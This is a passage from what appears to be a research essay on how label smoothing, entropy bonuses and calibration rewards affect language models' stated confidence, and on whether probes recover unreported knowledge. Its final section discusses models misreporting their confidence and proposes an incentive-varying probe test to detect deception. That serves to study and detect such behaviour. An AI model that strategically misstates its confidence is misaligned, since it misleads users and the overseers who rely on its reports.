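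A confidence penalty could work by strengthening entropy neurons, which would flatten the output and leave the rest of the computation intact. Nobody has shown that it does, and Stolfo and colleagues studied existing models rather than the effect of adding a penalty. Their result is also about how tokens rank within one prediction, so it doesn't settle what would happen to AUROC, which depends on how confidences rank across many predictions. An entropy neuron that is equally active on every question acts like a single temperature and is easy to undo, but one that is more active on some questions than on others can reorder the confidences. A probe might still detect the neuron's activity in the hidden state, even though the final probabilities no longer show it.

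The ideal effect of an entropy bonus is simpler. *SAGE* (2026) derives the best policy for a model trained with both an entropy bonus of weight β and a penalty of weight κ for moving away from a reference model π₀:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(κ/(κ+β)) · exp(rₐ/(κ+β))

This is equivalent to the best policy without the bonus, with its temperature set to 1 + β/κ. When the weights β and κ are equal, the temperature is 2. The bonus doesn't favor any answer over another, and anyone who knows the weights and has the full set of probabilities can reverse its effect. Real training may depart from this ideal, as it does with label smoothing.

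### Rewarding confidence instead

If penalties can leave knowledge unreported, the opposite intervention might bring it out. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. The large model (the student) may know better than its supervisor but learn to copy the supervisor's errors. To counter this, they added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. As *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) sets it out, the loss is

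(1 − γ) · cross-entropy with the supervisor's label + γ · cross-entropy with the student's own top answer

The weight γ starts at zero and grows during training. Label smoothing spreads part of each label's probability equally across all answers, whereas this loss gives that part to the answer the student already rates most likely. If the student rates A most likely, the supervisor's label is B, and γ is 0.5, the target is 50% A and 50% B instead of 100% B.

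Burns and colleagues measured how much the student closed the gap between its supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the large model scores 90%, a student that scores 75% has closed half the gap. Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the term slightly hurt smaller students, and it helped little or did harm on some tasks, for example when student and supervisor were close in size.

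The term strengthens whatever answer the student already favors, so the result depends on whether the student or the supervisor is right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 questions with two possible answers. If the student is right on 15 of these, keeping its own answers gives ten more right answers than copying the supervisor. If it is right on only 5, keeping them gives ten fewer, and training has made it more certain of 15 mistakes. The loss does not correct answers that both get wrong. Burns and colleagues also warn that the large models' original training may have included many of these tasks in some form, which could make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

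*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence term on far smaller models, from the GPT-2 family, and found only a slight improvement, less than in the earlier work. It used a low weight of 0.2 because the term could make training unstable with small batches.

Burns and colleagues also found that training can make the right answers easier for a linear probe to read. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model's last hidden state. After the model had trained on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, although those labels contained many errors. A probe's score could therefore rise or fall after a penalty because the network has rearranged its information, even if it has gained or lost none.

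### The same model before and after training

The closest thing to a before-and-after test used a calibration reward rather than a penalty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, which combines correctness and Brier score. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.230, so the trained model's stated confidence did carry information about individual answers.

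Guo, Gu and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after training, at the point where it states its confidence, and found them almost identical in every layer. The model's output probabilities changed mainly for the digits of the confidence figure, not for the reasoning before it. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. That is plausible, but their similarity measure summarizes the overall arrangement of the hidden states and could miss a small change that matters for confidence. Comparing a correctness probe's AUROC before and after training would test this more directly.

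Xi and colleagues show more directly that a model can learn to state the confidence a probe assigns. They replaced the confidence figures in a model's own responses with the probe's scores, then trained the base version of the same model on the edited responses. On the three unfamiliar collections, Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and its AUROC rose from 71.5% to 78.3%. Training on the same kind of responses with the original figures gave an ECE of 0.522.

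A calibration reward doesn't always draw out this much. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with the same type of reward. ECE fell, but the model still chose from a few high confidence values most of the time and rarely gave hard questions lower ones. It had seldom stated low confidence before training, so the reward had few low-confidence answers to reinforce.

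Very few comparable experiments, if any, have probed the hidden states of one language model trained with and without label smoothing or an entropy bonus. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* compared smoothed and unsmoothed models but did not probe their hidden states. The claim that these penalties hide knowledge in language models therefore rests mostly on inference from image classifiers, where logit normalization recovers much of the ranking that smoothed confidence loses. Entropy neurons provide a possible mechanism, which makes the inference more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

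### Unreported knowledge and deception

A model that reports less than a probe can find is not necessarily deceiving anyone. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie must contradict something the model believes. A probe's score is not a belief in this sense, because a model may contain information without using it to answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare their most extreme cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When Gemma answers "BMW" to the question about the Volvo bus, it more likely failed to retrieve the right answer than concealed it.

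Training can also make a model systematically misreport its confidence without any aim to mislead. If a model learns to understate its confidence under a flat penalty, its reports are unfaithful and misinform users, but the scoring rule is the cause, and changing it would fix the problem.

To test for deception, researchers would have to vary the incentive. They could ask a model for its confidence in the same answers, first under instructions that favor accuracy and then under instructions that favor sounding sure, while a probe tracks its internal estimate. If the probe's reading stays the same but the stated confidence changes with the incentive, the model is probably misreporting something it could report correctly. If the stated confidence is equally far from the probe's reading in both cases, the simpler explanation is that the model's words are only weakly linked to its internal estimate.
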